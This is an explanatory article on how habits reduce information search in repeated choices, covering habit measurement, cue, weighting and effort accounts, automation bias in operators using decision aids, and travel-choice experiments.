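# How habit replaces the search for information in repeated choices

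## What habit is and what it can do to information search

In psychology, a habit is a learned tendency to repeat an act when a familiar cue appears, with little deliberation. Habits spare people from deciding each time how to travel or what to buy, and most of the time the usual choice is a good one. But people who have made the same choice many times tend to look up less information before making it again, and they often repeat it after circumstances have changed. Researchers have looked for this pattern in commuters, shoppers, laboratory volunteers and people who supervise machines.

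*Data in context* (Müller, Kessler and colleagues, 2021) describes a machine that wraps chocolate bars. It stops often, and the cause may lie in the settings of the moulding unit further up the line, the bars themselves, the packaging material or the conditions around the machine. Suppose an operator (a person who supervises a technical process at work) has cleared hundreds of these stoppages and restarted at the same sealing temperature each time, nearly always with success. One morning the plant switches to a thinner film. When the machine stops, the operator clears the jam and restarts at the usual temperature, and the film melts.

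The restart may have a cause other than habit, though an onlooker would put it down to habit. The operator may not have been told about the film. Müller and colleagues point out that many plants do not pass information from earlier production steps to the operators of later ones. The operator may also have missed the notice among the alarms, since operators in the process industries often receive about 50 an hour, or may have thought about the film and misjudged it. The restart looks the same in every case, so identifying habit requires a definition based on more than the number of restarts, and some way of seeing what the operator looked at first.

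### Habit, routine and the trouble with counting

*By Force of Habit* (Verplanken, 2010) describes a habit as an act that a person performs often, with a high degree of automaticity, and in response to cues that recur in a stable setting. The cue may be a place, a time of day, the presence of certain people or a mood. For the operator, it is a stopped machine. An act may be automatic because the person is hardly aware of it, did not consciously intend it, finds it hard to control or spends little mental effort on it, but a habit need not have all four of these features. For example, someone may wash their hands without noticing but stop at once when asked, while a habitual snacker may be aware of snacking and still not stop.

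A habit is a tendency to act, as distinct from the act itself. Gardner, Lally and Labudek, in *Introducing the Habit Theory and Application Special Interest Group*, favour defining habit as a process because habit could not cause a behaviour if the word meant the behaviour itself. Under this definition, our operator can have a strong habit and still do something different on a given morning.

For decades, psychologists measured habit by counting past behaviour. One older proposal put the threshold at twice a month and ten times in all, though Verplanken notes that its proposers gave no rationale for it. The psychologist Icek Ajzen, whom Verplanken quotes, raised a deeper objection, which is that climbing a mountain takes conscious control however often the climber has gone up it before. Similarly, an operator who weighs the options at every stoppage and finds the usual temperature best each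 time will have the same record as one who no longer weighs anything. Frequent repetition is therefore necessary for a habit but does not prove that one exists.

When intentions change, someone who deliberates should act on the new intention, but someone with a strong habit may not. Verplanken cites a meta-analysis by Judith Ouellette and Wendy Wood in which intentions predicted behaviour fairly well when people performed it rarely. For frequent behaviour the link weakened, and past behaviour became the strongest predictor. In two studies that followed college students over time, Ji and Wood (2007) measured what the students intended to do (buy fast food, for instance) and how often they had already done it in a stable setting, then tested which of the two predicted what the students went on to do.

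A routine, as distinct from a habit, is the option a person has come to prefer through repeated choice in one kind of decision. In *Has the World Changed?*, participants acquired a routine by drawing from four decks of cards with unknown gains and losses until they had learned to favour the most attractive deck. Routines save effort and protect people from overreacting to chance fluctuations, but they do harm when the environment changes fundamentally. People can also form a routine for how to decide. *Do people learn option or strategy routines in multi-attribute decisions* (2013) distinguishes these strategy routines from option routines. Someone who always chooses the same temperature has an option routine, while someone who always reads the same gauge first has a strategy routine and may choose different temperatures on different days.

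It is not yet known whether a preference learned in the laboratory is as automatic as a restart practised for years. The answer matters a good deal for what the training experiments can show.

### How researchers measure habit strength

Habit strength is how readily a cue triggers an act. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they estimate it from questionnaires, quick choices in imagined situations, or counts of how often people perform the act.

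The best-known questionnaire is the Self-Report Habit Index, from Verplanken and Orbell's *Reflections on past behavior* (2003). Respondents rate on a seven-point scale how far they agree with twelve statements about a named behaviour, such as that it is something "I do automatically", "I start doing before I realize I'm doing it" or "I would find hard not to do". Some of the statements concern how often and how long the person has done it, and one concerns whether it is typically "me". Critics object that identity is not an essential part of habit and that asking about frequency makes the score partly a measure of repetition, so many researchers now use a subset of four items that cover only automaticity.

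It is odd to ask people to report on what they do without noticing. In *Reflecting on non-reflective action*, Gardner and Tang (2013) had 20 students think aloud while they filled in habit questionnaires about snacking, commuting and drinking. Of 1,440 answers, 150 showed some problem, such as a misread item or a failure of memory, and 18 of the 20 students gave at least one such answer. Among the index's statements, "I have no need to think about doing" caused the most trouble. It is somewhat reassuring that about 90 per cent of answers raised no problem, but a student can understand a question and still be wrong about how automatic the behaviour is.

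Habit can be measured without introspection by asking people to make quick choices. Participants hear of a series of trips, such as to the supermarket or to a friend in town, and must name a means of transport for each under time pressure. The more often they give the same answer across different trips, the stronger their habit is taken to be. The time pressure is meant to stop them from weighing the options, so that they give whatever answer the situation brings to mind. Verplanken, who helped to develop the method, concedes that it may also measure preferences or intentions, because a person who chose the car after careful thought will also say "car" for most trips. Researchers must also write and test a new set of situations for each new topic.

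Researchers also still measure habit by counting past behaviour, though in improved forms. Van der Waerden, Timmermans and Rodrigues da Silva mention travel diaries and annual mileage as indicators of habitual travel. Wood and colleagues multiply the frequency of an act by the stability of its setting, since repetition builds a habit only where the cue recurs. In the version that Gardner and Tang used, both parts run from 1 to 4 and the product from 1 to 16. A person who snacks nearly every day but only sometimes in the same place scores 4 × 2 = 8, and so does a person who snacks about once a week and always in the same place. The score measures how favourable conditions have been for a habit to form, not whether one formed.

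Even in a perfectly stable setting, a repetition has no fixed value. Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2009), in *How are habits formed*, asked 96 volunteers to take up a healthy act, such as eating fruit with lunch, and to rate its automaticity every day for twelve weeks. They then fitted each person's ratings to the curve

y = a − b·e^(−cx)

where y is automaticity, x the day of the study, a the plateau, b the distance from the starting point up to the plateau, and c the speed of the climb. Early days add a lot and later days hardly anything. The time people needed to reach 95 per cent of their plateau ranged from 18 to 254 days. (The study lasted only 84 days, so the longer times are extrapolations from the curve.) The curve fitted well for 39 of the 82 people who supplied enough data, which is under half. So two operators with 200 restarts each may differ widely in habit strength,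 and an operator with 2,000 may have no stronger a habit than one with 500.

### How researchers measure search

Information search means looking up facts about the situation or the options before choosing. The classic way to measure it is with an information board, typically a table with the options across the top and their attributes down the side. The facts are covered, and participants uncover them one at a time. In Mouselab, a computer version, participants open the boxes with the mouse, and the software records how many facts they looked at, which ones, and in what order. Eye tracking leaves the facts uncovered and uses a camera to record what people look at and for how long. It disturbs natural behaviour less, but people can look at a number without taking it in.

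In more lifelike tasks, the software can log clicks. In *Information acquisition in Adapt/Exchange decisions* (2025), Müller and Pohl gave participants a simulated engineering job: specifying a part that turns a chocolate bar inside a wrapping machine. Participants could adjust the part already in use or replace it with a different type, and they had to go through each solution's properties step by step to find out how good it was. They checked the replacement least often when the current part met every requirement. Those who still checked it then were mostly a few people who went straight for the new part.

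Müller and Pohl interpret this as partial support for satisficing, which means stopping the search at the first option that is good enough. People tended to ignore the alternative even though they had no years of experience with the "existing" part, which was only described that way in the instructions. So neither a short search nor a long record of repetition proves habit. Some people also skip a fact because they already know it. Evidence for habit's role would be a finding that search shrinks as measured habit strength grows, while the task and the person's knowledge stay the same.

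### Three ways to miss a change

Verplanken writes that people with strong habits have "tunnel vision". The phrase is apt, but it covers at least three effects that researchers measure in different ways.

The simplest effect is *reduced search*: the person looks up less information. Our operator restarts the machine without opening the page that lists the packaging material. *Habit, information acquisition, and the process of making travel mode choices* (Verplanken, Aarts and Van Knippenberg, 1997) reported this effect in people with strong travel habits. Counting the boxes a person opens will reveal it.

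In *one-sided search*, the person looks mainly for facts that favour the usual option, though the amount of searching may not change at all. The operator opens several pages, all about successful earlier restarts at the usual temperature. Glöckner and Betsch (2008), in *Modeling option and strategy choices with connectionist networks*, suggest that this could start when an option's past success gives someone a hunch that it is better. That person may then look for evidence in its favour or against its rival. To detect one-sided search, an experimenter has to know which covered facts support which option, because counting the opened boxes will not reveal it.

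People can search one-sidedly without wishing to protect a favourite option. Müller and colleagues describe people who wonder whether cold makes chocolate bars break and so inspect cold days and broken bars, neglecting warm days and whole ones. They are testing the cases where they expect to find something, but the resulting sample can still mislead them. Early luck can also skew a search. An operator who once caught a fault by checking the machine's cooling will check it again, while one who found nothing in the first checks may give up and never learn that cooling matters.

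The last effect is *underweighting*, in which the person finds the contrary facts but gives them little weight. The operator reads that the film is thinner and decides that it will probably be fine. This cannot be detected from a record of the search, since the search was complete. Glöckner and Betsch stress that experimenters can observe what people look up and what they choose, but not how they weigh the information. For example, a person who always picks the option with the highest expected value will seem to care about only one attribute if that is the only one they have seen.

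Researchers have to infer how much weight people give to each piece of information. In one experiment that Glöckner and Betsch report, participants rated how well various clues predict a city's size, thought about which of two cities was larger, and then rated the same clues differently. Other studies they review found that as people form a decision, they devalue or ignore information that supports the option they are coming to reject, without realising it. Another method is regression, which *Habit and information use in travel mode choices* (1997) used to estimate how much each piece of information had contributed to each participant's judgments. It found that people with stronger habits used information less elaborately.

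All three effects end with the same melted film, so we can't tell from a repeated choice alone which effect caused it. They also need different remedies. A prominent notice about the new film might help an operator who never opened the page, but it would do little for one who read the page and dismissed it.

### Accepting and dismissing an aid

Now suppose the plant installs a decision aid, a system that recommends an action or raises an alarm but leaves the decision to a person. After each stoppage, it recommends a sealing temperature, which the operator confirms or overrides. The sensible safeguard is cross-checking, or comparing the aid's advice with other available information before acting on it. Here, the operator would glance at the material code and perhaps at the last few seals.

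After months of good advice, the operator's usual option may become "confirm". The cue is the message on the screen, the act is a key press, and the temperature no longer affects the choice. All three effects on search can occur here too. The operator may confirm without looking, may look only at the reading on which the aid based its proposal, or may see a reading that contradicts the proposal and trust the aid anyway.

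Human-factors researchers use the term automation bias for one family of the resulting errors, in which a person doesn't seek or weigh other information and so follows an aid's wrong advice or misses something it failed to report. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) calls these commission errors and omission errors, respectively. Müller and Pohl describe the evidence on cross-checking as mixed, with many reports of over-reliance but also cases in which people checked quite thoroughly.

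In theory, an operator can just as easily form the opposite habit of dismissing the aid's alarms. When an aid raises dozens of alarms an hour, most of them irrelevant, the operator gets plenty of practice at silencing them. After enough repetitions, dismissing an alarm becomes the usual response, and the operator dismisses the one about the film too. This error falls outside the definition of automation bias, since the aid was right and the operator ignored it, but in both cases the operator did not look at the material code.

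A missing cross-check also does not show on its own that an operator is acting from habit. The operator may have good reasons to trust an aid that is nearly always right, or to distrust one that is usually wrong, and the 2010 review links complacency about automation to moments when other tasks compete for attention. Clearer evidence of habit would be an operator who has time to spare, can plainly see the material code, and has seen this aid fail on new film before, but still presses the usual key.

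## Theories of why people stop looking

An operator with time to spare and the material code in plain view may still restart the machine without looking at the code. Psychologists, economists and neuroscientists have developed three theories of why. In the cue account, the stopped machine triggers the restart before the operator considers whether to look. In the weighting account, the operator does consider what to do, but gives so much weight to hundreds of good restarts that the answer seems obvious at once. In the effort account, the operator has learned that the code is nearly always the same as yesterday's and no longer bothers to check it. Any of these theories can explain a melted film, but they differ on what would make the operator look.

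### The cue account

In the 1970s the psychologist Harry Triandis proposed that behaviour depends on both habit and intention. According to *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood, Mazar and Neal, 2021), he held that people act on their intentions while a habit is weak, but that a strong habit guides them with little influence from intention. *Choice Model for Buyer Behavior* lists two further components of his model, physiological arousal and "facilitating conditions", circumstances that make the act easier or harder.

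Search comes into this theory only indirectly. People usually look things up to decide what to do, and if the decision no longer controls what they do, they have little use for the information.

Wood and Neal (2007), in *A New Look at Habits and the Habit–Goal Interface*, describe how a cue comes to trigger an action that first depended on an intention. Someone who buys a newspaper with their morning coffee may at first do so because they want the news. Each purchase strengthens a link in memory between the setting (the barista, the act of ordering) and picking up the paper. After enough mornings, seeing the barista is enough to prompt the purchase, even if the person doesn't think about wanting the news. Because the link builds slowly, it survives one unusual morning, but it also persists when the person's aims change.

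Wood and Neal leave open how a cue prompts an act. The two may simply be associated, or the setting may have taken on some of the value of past rewards, so that people feel vaguely drawn to the act there, whatever it would bring them now. Wood and Neal concede that researchers have yet to show that a simple association can start an act, such as buying popcorn on entering a cinema, rather than just change how people carry out an act already under way.

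On this account, people skip the search because the habit is faster. Wood and colleagues compare it to a horse race in which the practised response comes to mind before any rival. They cite an experiment in which people practised pressing a particular key for each of several Phoenician letters, then learned that the correct keys had changed. People pressed the new keys when they had enough time but went back to the old ones when hurried. The operator can likewise still stop and read the code, but when the habit is strong, restarting comes to mind first and holding back takes effort.

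Verplanken and Aarts (1999), in *Habit, Attitude, and Planned Behaviour*, argue that a habit also brings a "habitual mind-set", a lasting outlook that makes a person less attentive to new information and to other courses of action. The difference matters for laboratory work because an information board lacks the everyday cues that trigger a habit. If only the cue suppresses search, people with strong habits should search about as much as anyone else in the laboratory, unless the task description is itself enough of a cue. A lasting mind-set could reduce their search even without a cue.

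Verplanken and Aarts also treat habit as the automatic pursuit of a goal. For example, the morning brings to mind the goal of getting to work, which brings to mind the car. Wood and Neal deny that goals trigger habits in this way. They point to rats that had pressed a bar for food so often that they kept pressing even after experimenters had fed them until they were full or paired the food with a toxin. Rats with less practice soon stopped. Wood and colleagues report something similar in people. Cinema-goers with a strong popcorn habit ate stale popcorn even though they said they disliked it, while those with weaker habits ate less stale popcorn than fresh. In a darkened meeting room, people with strong habits also ate less of the stale popcorn.

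Critics reply that all action serves some goal. One of them, De Houwer, suggests that regular cinema-goers may value eating popcorn as part of the outing. Wood and colleagues object that no experiment could refute this kind of reply, since a critic can always propose another goal afterwards. Their objection is fair when the goal is proposed after the results are in, but experimenters can test the claim if the critic names the goal beforehand. If habits depend on goals, a new goal, such as wasting less film, should weaken the wrapping-machine operator's habitual restart. Otherwise, the new goal will help only when the operator makes an effort to hold the restart back.

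### The weighting account

In the weighting account, the operator decides, perhaps within a second or two, but the routine has already biased the decision. In the psychologist Tilmann Betsch's preference theory (2005), a person whose choice turns out well or badly comes to associate the option with a pleasant or unpleasant reaction, and feels that reaction immediately on meeting the option again. An operator who has had good results with the usual temperature therefore feels straight away that it is right.

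Glöckner and Betsch developed this idea into a network that a computer can simulate. Its nodes are the options and the facts and goals that bear on the choice. Each node has an activation between −1 and 1. A fact has a positive link to each option it supports and a negative link to each option it counts against. Rival options have strong negative links to each other because the person can choose only one. In our operator's network, past success would give the usual temperature a strong positive link to the goal of keeping the machine running.

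The simulation starts with every node at zero and then updates all of them together, many times over. When a node's input is positive, its activation changes by the rule

a(t+1) = 0.95·a(t) + input·(1 − a(t))

where a(t) is the present activation and the input is the sum of the neighbouring activations, each multiplied by the strength of its link. (When the input is negative, the last bracket becomes a(t) + 1.) With a steady input of 0.2, a node at 0.4 moves to 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50 in one step and eventually levels off at 0.8.

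The links in the network run both ways, so it doesn't simply add up reasons. Facts activate options, but the leading option also activates the facts in its favour and reduces the activation of those against it. A small early lead therefore grows until the activations stop changing, and by then the thinner film may seem a minor detail.

Glöckner and Betsch use "consistency", C, to mean how well the nodes fit together once the network has settled. If C reaches a threshold θ, the person takes the leading option. If it doesn't, they deliberately look things up, search memory or reinterpret what they already know. A strong routine usually produces a consistent network at once, so the person doesn't search. If they do search, they may start from the hunch that the usual option is better, and any contrary fact they find enters a network that already favors that option. The same mechanism can thus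 produce reduced search, one-sided search and underweighting of contrary facts.

Glöckner and Betsch point out that a consistent picture can still be badly wrong, because its links may not match the environment. Under their model, relapse is also likely. An operator who realises that the film has changed can deliberately discount the past success of the usual temperature, but only temporarily, because lasting change requires new experience. The operator may therefore choose the right temperature while thinking about the change, then go back to the old one a week later.

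The threshold, θ, is harder to determine. In the model, it falls when time is short and rises when the decision matters, which is plausible. But unless θ can be measured beforehand, almost any amount of search will fit some value of it.

Feelings are not essential to the weighting account. In Bayesian versions, the frequency of past choices acts as a prior, meaning the odds a person starts from before considering the present facts. Bayes' rule then combines the two by simple addition:

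log of final odds = log of prior odds + log of the evidence ratio

Suppose an operator has chosen the usual temperature on 90 of 100 occasions and treats this record as a prior. Before looking at any new evidence, the operator puts the odds at 9 to 1 in favour of that temperature. Evidence that favours another temperature by 5 to 1 would convince a newcomer with no prior leaning, but this operator would still favour the usual temperature by 9 to 5.

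Badman, Hills and Akaishi (2020), in *Multiscale Computation and Dynamic Attention in Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, describe a model of the same form for people who judge, over and over, which of two directions a display is moving in. The model contains a running estimate of the person's recent choices, CE, which changes after each choice C (−1 for left, 1 for right):

new CE = old CE + α·(C − old CE)

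The log odds of choosing "right" next time are then εM + βCE, where M is the motion on the screen and the researchers fit α, ε and β to the data. These formulas don't include reward, so choosing "right" makes "right" more likely next time, whether or not it was the correct answer. Later laboratory tests have tried to isolate this pure form of repetition bias.

Treating one's own past choices as evidence may be reasonable. Those 90 restarts provide a good deal of information if the operator checked the facts before each one. But if the operator checked only before the first ten and then copied them 80 times, the record contains only ten restarts' worth of evidence, and the prior gives that evidence nine times the weight it should have.

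### The effort account

A person may also stop looking because the search takes effort and seldom changes the outcome. Herbert Simon, an early critic of the textbook account of rational choice, doubted that people could anticipate and weigh every consequence of every option. He proposed that they instead "satisfice", taking the first option that meets a set standard. An operator who is content with 95 good seals in 100 will therefore not look for another temperature while the usual one gives 96, even if another would give 99.

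In the economist Christopher Sims's theory of rational inattention, people divide limited attention among sources of information by weighing how much each would tell them against the effort of taking it in (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026, *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*). Unlike a satisficer, a rationally inattentive operator would look for a better temperature when the expected gain was large enough, even if the present one was fine. Dong and colleagues cite work by Vasconcelos and colleagues that explains over-reliance on AI advice in the same way, with users weighing the effort of verifying an answer against the ease of accepting it.

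Neuroscientists have built similar trade-offs into models of learning. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, assume that habit is faster than deliberation but less flexible, and work out a nearly optimal balance between search time and accuracy. *The Mixed Instrumental Controller* uses the value of information to combine habitual choice with mental simulation. *Model averaging, optimal inference, and habit formation* contrasts two explanations of habit. In the first, habits save computation or attention. In the second, control goes to whichever of two brain systems has the less uncertain estimates, which after long practice is the habit system.

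Rats show this saving in experiments described by Badman and colleagues. At the fork of a maze, the rats at first seemed to deliberate, while activity in the hippocampus and related areas seemed to move through places in the two arms ahead. Both declined as the rats learned. Learning can evidently reduce mental search as well as search on a screen. Badman and colleagues note that it is still unclear whether the brain comes to favour the most recent choices or the most valuable ones. Only favouring the most valuable ones would fit a theory that people stop looking because it is a sensible way to save effort.

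The neural autopilot model of Peter Landry, Ryan Webb and Colin Camerer adds a rule for when people start thinking again. In *Neural autopilot and context-sensitivity of habits*, Camerer and Li (2021) hypothesise that a cue triggers a habit when the reward from the habitual act is reliable. They measure reliability by the reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward a person gets and the reward they expected. In *A Neurally-Inspired Model of Habit and its Empirical Implications*, Camerer describes a habit as forming when these errors move towards zero, and deliberate choice as resuming when their average size exceeds a threshold. Our operator stays on autopilot while restarts go as expected, but starts comparing temperatures again when a run of melted film produces large errors.

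The economist Ariel Pakes thinks the neuro-autopilot theory of habit is close to rational inattention. In *Comment on: A Neuro-Autopilot Theory of Habit* (2023), which discusses a study of canned tuna purchases, Pakes restates the model as one in which shoppers are inattentive until their usual product becomes better or worse for them, or a competing product changes noticeably. Pakes also criticizes the model for assuming that shoppers who reconsider know how much they would like every product, although the effort of working this out was supposed to be the reason for the habit.

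In another question, Pakes takes the model to imply that the more often someone has bought a product, the smaller the change needed to make them reconsider. The cue account suggests the opposite, because repetition strengthens the link between the cue and the act.

Researchers also disagree about how the brain uses reward errors. In the framework of *Dopamine role in learning and action inference*, the goal-directed system learns from these errors, but the habit system does not. This would undermine the idea that habits consist of stored rewards. It would not by itself rule out the autopilot model, which uses the errors to switch between habit and deliberation.

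### How often it pays to check

To see how often a person should check under the effort account, suppose that each check takes an amount of effort c, and that on each occasion there is a chance h that an alternative has become better than the usual option by an amount G. The person checks every n occasions and switches if the alternative has become better.

Spread over n occasions, one check costs c/n per occasion. The rest of the cost comes from improvements that the person has not yet noticed. If an improvement arrives just as the person checks, they miss nothing. If it arrives on the next occasion, they miss out on it n − 1 times before the next check, and if it arrives on the last occasion before that check, they miss out once. The average is (n − 1)/2, so

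cost per occasion ≈ c/n + hG(n − 1)/2

Rarer checks make the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest at

n = √(2c/(hG))

The formula is approximate because it counts a second improvement between checks as a separate loss, which slightly overstates the total loss when changes are frequent.

With c = 2, h = 0.01 and G = 4, the best n is 10, which gives a cost per occasion of 0.20 + 0.18 = 0.38, compared with 2 for checking every time. Skipping nine checks out of ten is therefore the right choice here, though a supervisor who saw nine unchecked restarts in a row might well call it careless.

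If h rises to 0.04, improvements come four times as often. The best n drops to 5, with a loss of 0.72, while a person who still checks every tenth occasion loses 0.92. The extra 0.20 is modest, but the person can find out that h has risen only by checking. The usual option works as well as before, so using it doesn't reveal the improvements they are missing.

Someone who keeps checking every tenth occasion will probably notice the change, because checks now find an improvement about one time in three instead of one in ten. Even so, there is a 13 per cent chance that five checks in a row, covering fifty occasions, will find nothing. A person who concludes from this that checking is pointless, and so checks less, will take even longer to notice, and one who stops checking will never notice. A habit that was sensible when it formed can therefore persist after conditions have changed. Badman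 and colleagues argue more generally that narrowing one's options is efficient while the environment is stable but risks bias when it becomes more dynamic.

The autopilot's alarm would not always get a person out of this trap, because it depends on surprise. The thinner film surprises the operator by melting. But suppose the supplier had instead improved the film so that it sealed faster at a cooler setting and still sealed well at the usual one. The restarts would keep working as expected, and the operator would have no reason to reconsider.

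Trying alternatives has risks, though. Wood and colleagues report an experiment by Schwabe and Wolf in which a choice that had brought rewards stopped doing so during some blocks of trials and then started again. Participants whom the experimenters had stressed kept making that choice, while the others tried alternatives. The stressed group earned more overall because the others were still exploring when the rewards returned.

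### Where the predictions differ

The predictions below follow from the accounts in their simplest forms.

| | Cue account | Weighting account | Effort account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of search | Low where the usual cue is present | Low when the usual option quickly looks best | Low when looking is costly or seldom pays |
| Direction of search | No particular tilt | Towards facts that favour the usual option | Towards facts that could change the choice |
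| Time pressure | Less search, as there is no time to hold the act back | Less search, as the threshold falls | Less search, as time spent looking costs more |
| Signs of novelty | Search returns if the cue itself changes | Search returns if the news upsets a consistent picture | Search returns if change seems likelier or results become surprising |
| Higher stakes | Little effect unless the person makes an effort to override the habit | More search, still tilted | More frequent checks |

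Which facts people look up is a better test of these accounts than whether they search less under time pressure, because less search by hurried people is consistent with every account. A person who wants to save effort has little reason to look up facts that confirm the usual choice, since those facts cannot change it. If people clearly preferred such facts, that would support the weighting account, provided the experimenter could rule out other reasons for looking at them.

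The accounts differ in what they predict when a cue changes and when the facts change. Wood and colleagues describe students who transferred to a new university. When the setting for exercise stayed much the same, such as an indoor track at both places, students with strong exercise habits kept them up whatever their intentions. When the setting changed, only those with strong intentions persisted. Students learn nothing from a new track about whether exercise is still worthwhile, so it is hard to see why someone who repeats a choice to save effort would respond this way. The thinner film, by contrast, changes the facts but leaves the cue, a stopped machine, as it was. Under the cue account, the operator has no prompt to search, while the other accounts allow that a notice about the film could provide one.

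The effort account lets us calculate the effect of higher stakes. In the illustration, raising G from 4 to 16 with h still at 0.01 cuts the best interval from 10 to 5. The cue account gives less reason to expect incentives to help, and Wood and Neal support it with an experiment by Neal, Pascoe and Wood. Participants learned to predict rain or sunshine from shapes on cards. One group learned by guessing and getting feedback while also counting tones, which favours habit. Another group studied the cards together with the answers, which favours explicit rules. Offering payment for good performance improved the predictions of the group that had learned rules and worsened those of the group that had learned by habit. But the participants had nothing to look up, so the experiment did not test whether higher stakes would have made them search.

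To test the cue account against the effort account, experimenters could make the information very easy to get, but they would also have to measure separately how much effort looking takes. If the material code lights up beside the restart button, an operator who was only saving effort should read it. If the operator still does not, a defender of rational inattention can answer that reading even a short code takes some attention, just as a critic of Wood and colleagues can always find another goal. Experimenters could check that answer by, for example, seeing how readily newcomers read the same code.

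The accounts may also describe different stages in the same person. An operator may check less often in the first months because checks rarely reveal a problem, then come to regard the usual temperature as the right one, and after some years restart the machine without checking as soon as they see it stop. The right explanation for the missing check would then depend on how long the operator had done the job.

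## Experiments on people who already have a habit

Most experiments on long-standing habits concern travel. Nearly everyone makes the same few trips repeatedly, and people differ in how firmly they have settled on one way of making them. Experimenters can therefore measure the strength of each person's existing habit instead of creating one, give everyone the same decision, and compare what information people look up.

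### What travellers look up

Verplanken and colleagues made this comparison in three studies of how people choose a means of transport. Based on Triandis's theory, they expected people with stronger habits to choose in a less elaborate way. The studies covered information about the situation, which for a trip into town might include the weather and how much there is to carry, and information about the options, such as how long the bus takes.

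Participants with a strong habit of using one means of transport looked up less information than those with a weak habit, and they appeared to use simpler strategies. A person using an elaborate strategy might compare every option on every attribute, which would require looking up 24 facts for four means of transport and six attributes. With a simpler strategy, they might check the usual option on two or three attributes and stop if nothing is wrong with it.

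The kind of information matters because participants with strong habits may have known more about their options. A regular traveller may know how long the bus takes, but nobody can know the weather on a trip that an experimenter has made up. Better knowledge of the options therefore can't easily explain why people with strong habits pay less attention to the situation. However, they may have known that they would drive whatever the weather, which would have made looking up the forecast wasted effort, in line with the effort account.

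The difference also appeared without everyday cues such as car keys or a front door. This gives some support to the lasting "mind-set" that Verplanken and Aarts proposed, although mentioning a familiar trip may be enough of a cue for someone who always drives.

### Two attempts to remove the difference

Verplanken and colleagues then tried to eliminate the effect. In one attempt they made participants accountable for their choices, which usually means telling people that they will have to explain their choices afterwards. Accountability raised the amount of information that participants acquired, but it did not interact with habit. To take invented numbers, if weak-habit participants look up 12 facts and strong-habit participants 8, accountability might raise these to 15 and 11, leaving the gap of four unchanged.

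A strong habit does not seem to make people unable to search, since they look up more when they have a reason to. If strong-habit participants had merely been careless about an imaginary trip, accountability should have narrowed the gap. The results still fit an explanation based on knowledge, because someone who already knows the bus times does not need to look them up to defend a choice. Detecting an interaction takes a larger sample than detecting a simple difference of similar size, so accountability may have increased searching somewhat more in one group without the studies showing it.

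In the other attempt, the experimenters directed participants' attention to the process of choosing over a series of choices. This overrode the effect of habit at first, but the effect came back in later trials, even though the experimenters had done nothing to restore it.

A fixed difference in knowledge cannot explain this pattern by itself, because strong-habit participants did not know less at the beginning than at the end. The cue account explains it better if people tire of holding back a habitual response. The weighting account also predicts a relapse. But the early trials may also have taught participants which facts could change their minds. Those with a settled preference would soon have found that hardly any facts could, and stopped looking for information.

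The effect of attention may last longer when people apply it to their own journeys. In *The role of habit in travel behaviour*, Davis summarises an experiment with 71 car users in which advice on planning trips weakened the link between their car habit and how much they drove.

### Information and intentions that lose their influence

To find out how much weight people give to what they read, Aarts and colleagues, in *Habit and information use in travel mode choices*, had 82 students judge trips whose circumstances varied, and ran a separate regression on each student's judgments. For a cyclist, such a regression might take the form

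rating of the bicycle = a + b₁·rain + b₂·luggage + b₃·distance

where each b shows how far the rating moves when that circumstance changes. Suppose one student's rating drops by three points for rain, two for heavy luggage and one for every extra kilometre, while another's drops only with distance. The regression would credit the first student with using three circumstances and the second with using one, whatever either of them said about the rain.

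Students with stronger habits used the information less elaborately, and again this held whether or not the experimenters had made them accountable. However, a student who considers each trip carefully and gives the car the highest rating every time will get a weight of zero for every circumstance, just like a student who never considered anything. The regression shows which facts affected the answers, and facts may have no effect because the car really is the best choice for all of those trips.

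In a field experiment published in 1998, Verplanken, Aarts and others found that intentions predicted how much people used their cars only when their car habit was weak, as Triandis's theory predicts. This goes further than the studies of search because it concerns journeys people actually made, but it doesn't show whether they looked anything up first. The weak link between intentions and driving among people with strong habits could also have a statistical explanation. If nearly all of them intend to drive and do drive, there is little variation in driving for intentions to predict, so the link will look weak even if they are all acting on purpose.

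### Commuters who receive traffic information

A more recent experiment, reported in *Analysis of the Conflict between Car Commuter's Route Choice Habitual Behavior* (Liu, 2022), tracked drivers' route choices as they gained access to more information. Liu recruited 57 people who drove to work at least twice a week and analysed data from 53. Each made fifty simulated trips to work, choosing between two urban routes and a ring road, with instructions to arrive by nine. For the first thirty trips, participants learned only the outcome of the route they had chosen. From the 31st, they could click a button to see the predicted travel time on every route. From the 41st, those who set out on an urban route also saw a road sign with predicted times for the two ways of finishing the journey.

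Liu treated the first ten trips as a warm-up. Over the next twenty trips, 22 participants took the same route more than sixteen times. Over another twenty trips with predictions available, only two participants did so. Participants took longer to choose when the information first appeared, then sped up again and clicked the button less. Liu concludes that traffic information weakens habits at first, but that some features of habit, such as automatic responding, return as people get used to the information.

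Participants clearly repeated their routes less, but this may only show that they were sensible. The fastest route changed from trip to trip, and the predicted times were within about 10 per cent of the actual times, so anyone who used the predictions would have varied their route.

The evidence for a return of habit is weaker. Participants whom Liu classed as having no habit clicked the button 379 times in the first ten trips with information and 198 times in the last ten. Their response times fell by about a quarter. They had no habit to return to, so growing familiarity with the task is probably enough to explain why they clicked less, and it could explain the same decline in participants who did have a habit.

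Liu also reports that people with strong habits searched least, looking up the predictions on 15 per cent of trips while the other groups did so on more than half. But only two people had a strong habit by then, and Liu classified participants by a questionnaire they filled in afterwards about these same trips. Someone who ignores the button and stays on one road will naturally report having chosen it without thinking. The lack of search may therefore have produced the high habit score, rather than the reverse.

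The questionnaire scores closely matched the recorded choices, but Liu had made part of the payment depend on that match and dropped the participants whose scores and choices disagreed.

Liu suggests that those two people stopped looking because they could accept a slightly longer journey or already felt sure of the times. Both reasons fit the effort account. Going by Liu's averages for each stretch of road, the urban routes took 33 and 35 minutes and the ring road 37, so a driver who never checked would not lose much time.

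Contrary to Liu's expectations, participants followed the predictions more often when they had clicked to see them than when the road sign showed them automatically. Liu takes this to mean that information has more influence when people seek it out. It may equally mean that the people who clicked were already prepared to change their route.

All the participants in Liu's experiment were commuters, but the habit it tested was formed over thirty choices among fictional roads. The experiment is therefore better evidence about new routines than about the drive to work that these people had been making for years.

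### Ajzen's objection and the bus ticket

The travel studies of the 1990s share a weakness, which is that the experimenters could assign people to be accountable or to pay attention, but could not assign them a strong habit. People who always drive may live far from a bus stop or have children to drop off on the way. Some will already know the alternatives well because they compared them long ago, and others may not care how they travel. Any of these reasons, rather than automaticity, might lead them to look up less information than other people.

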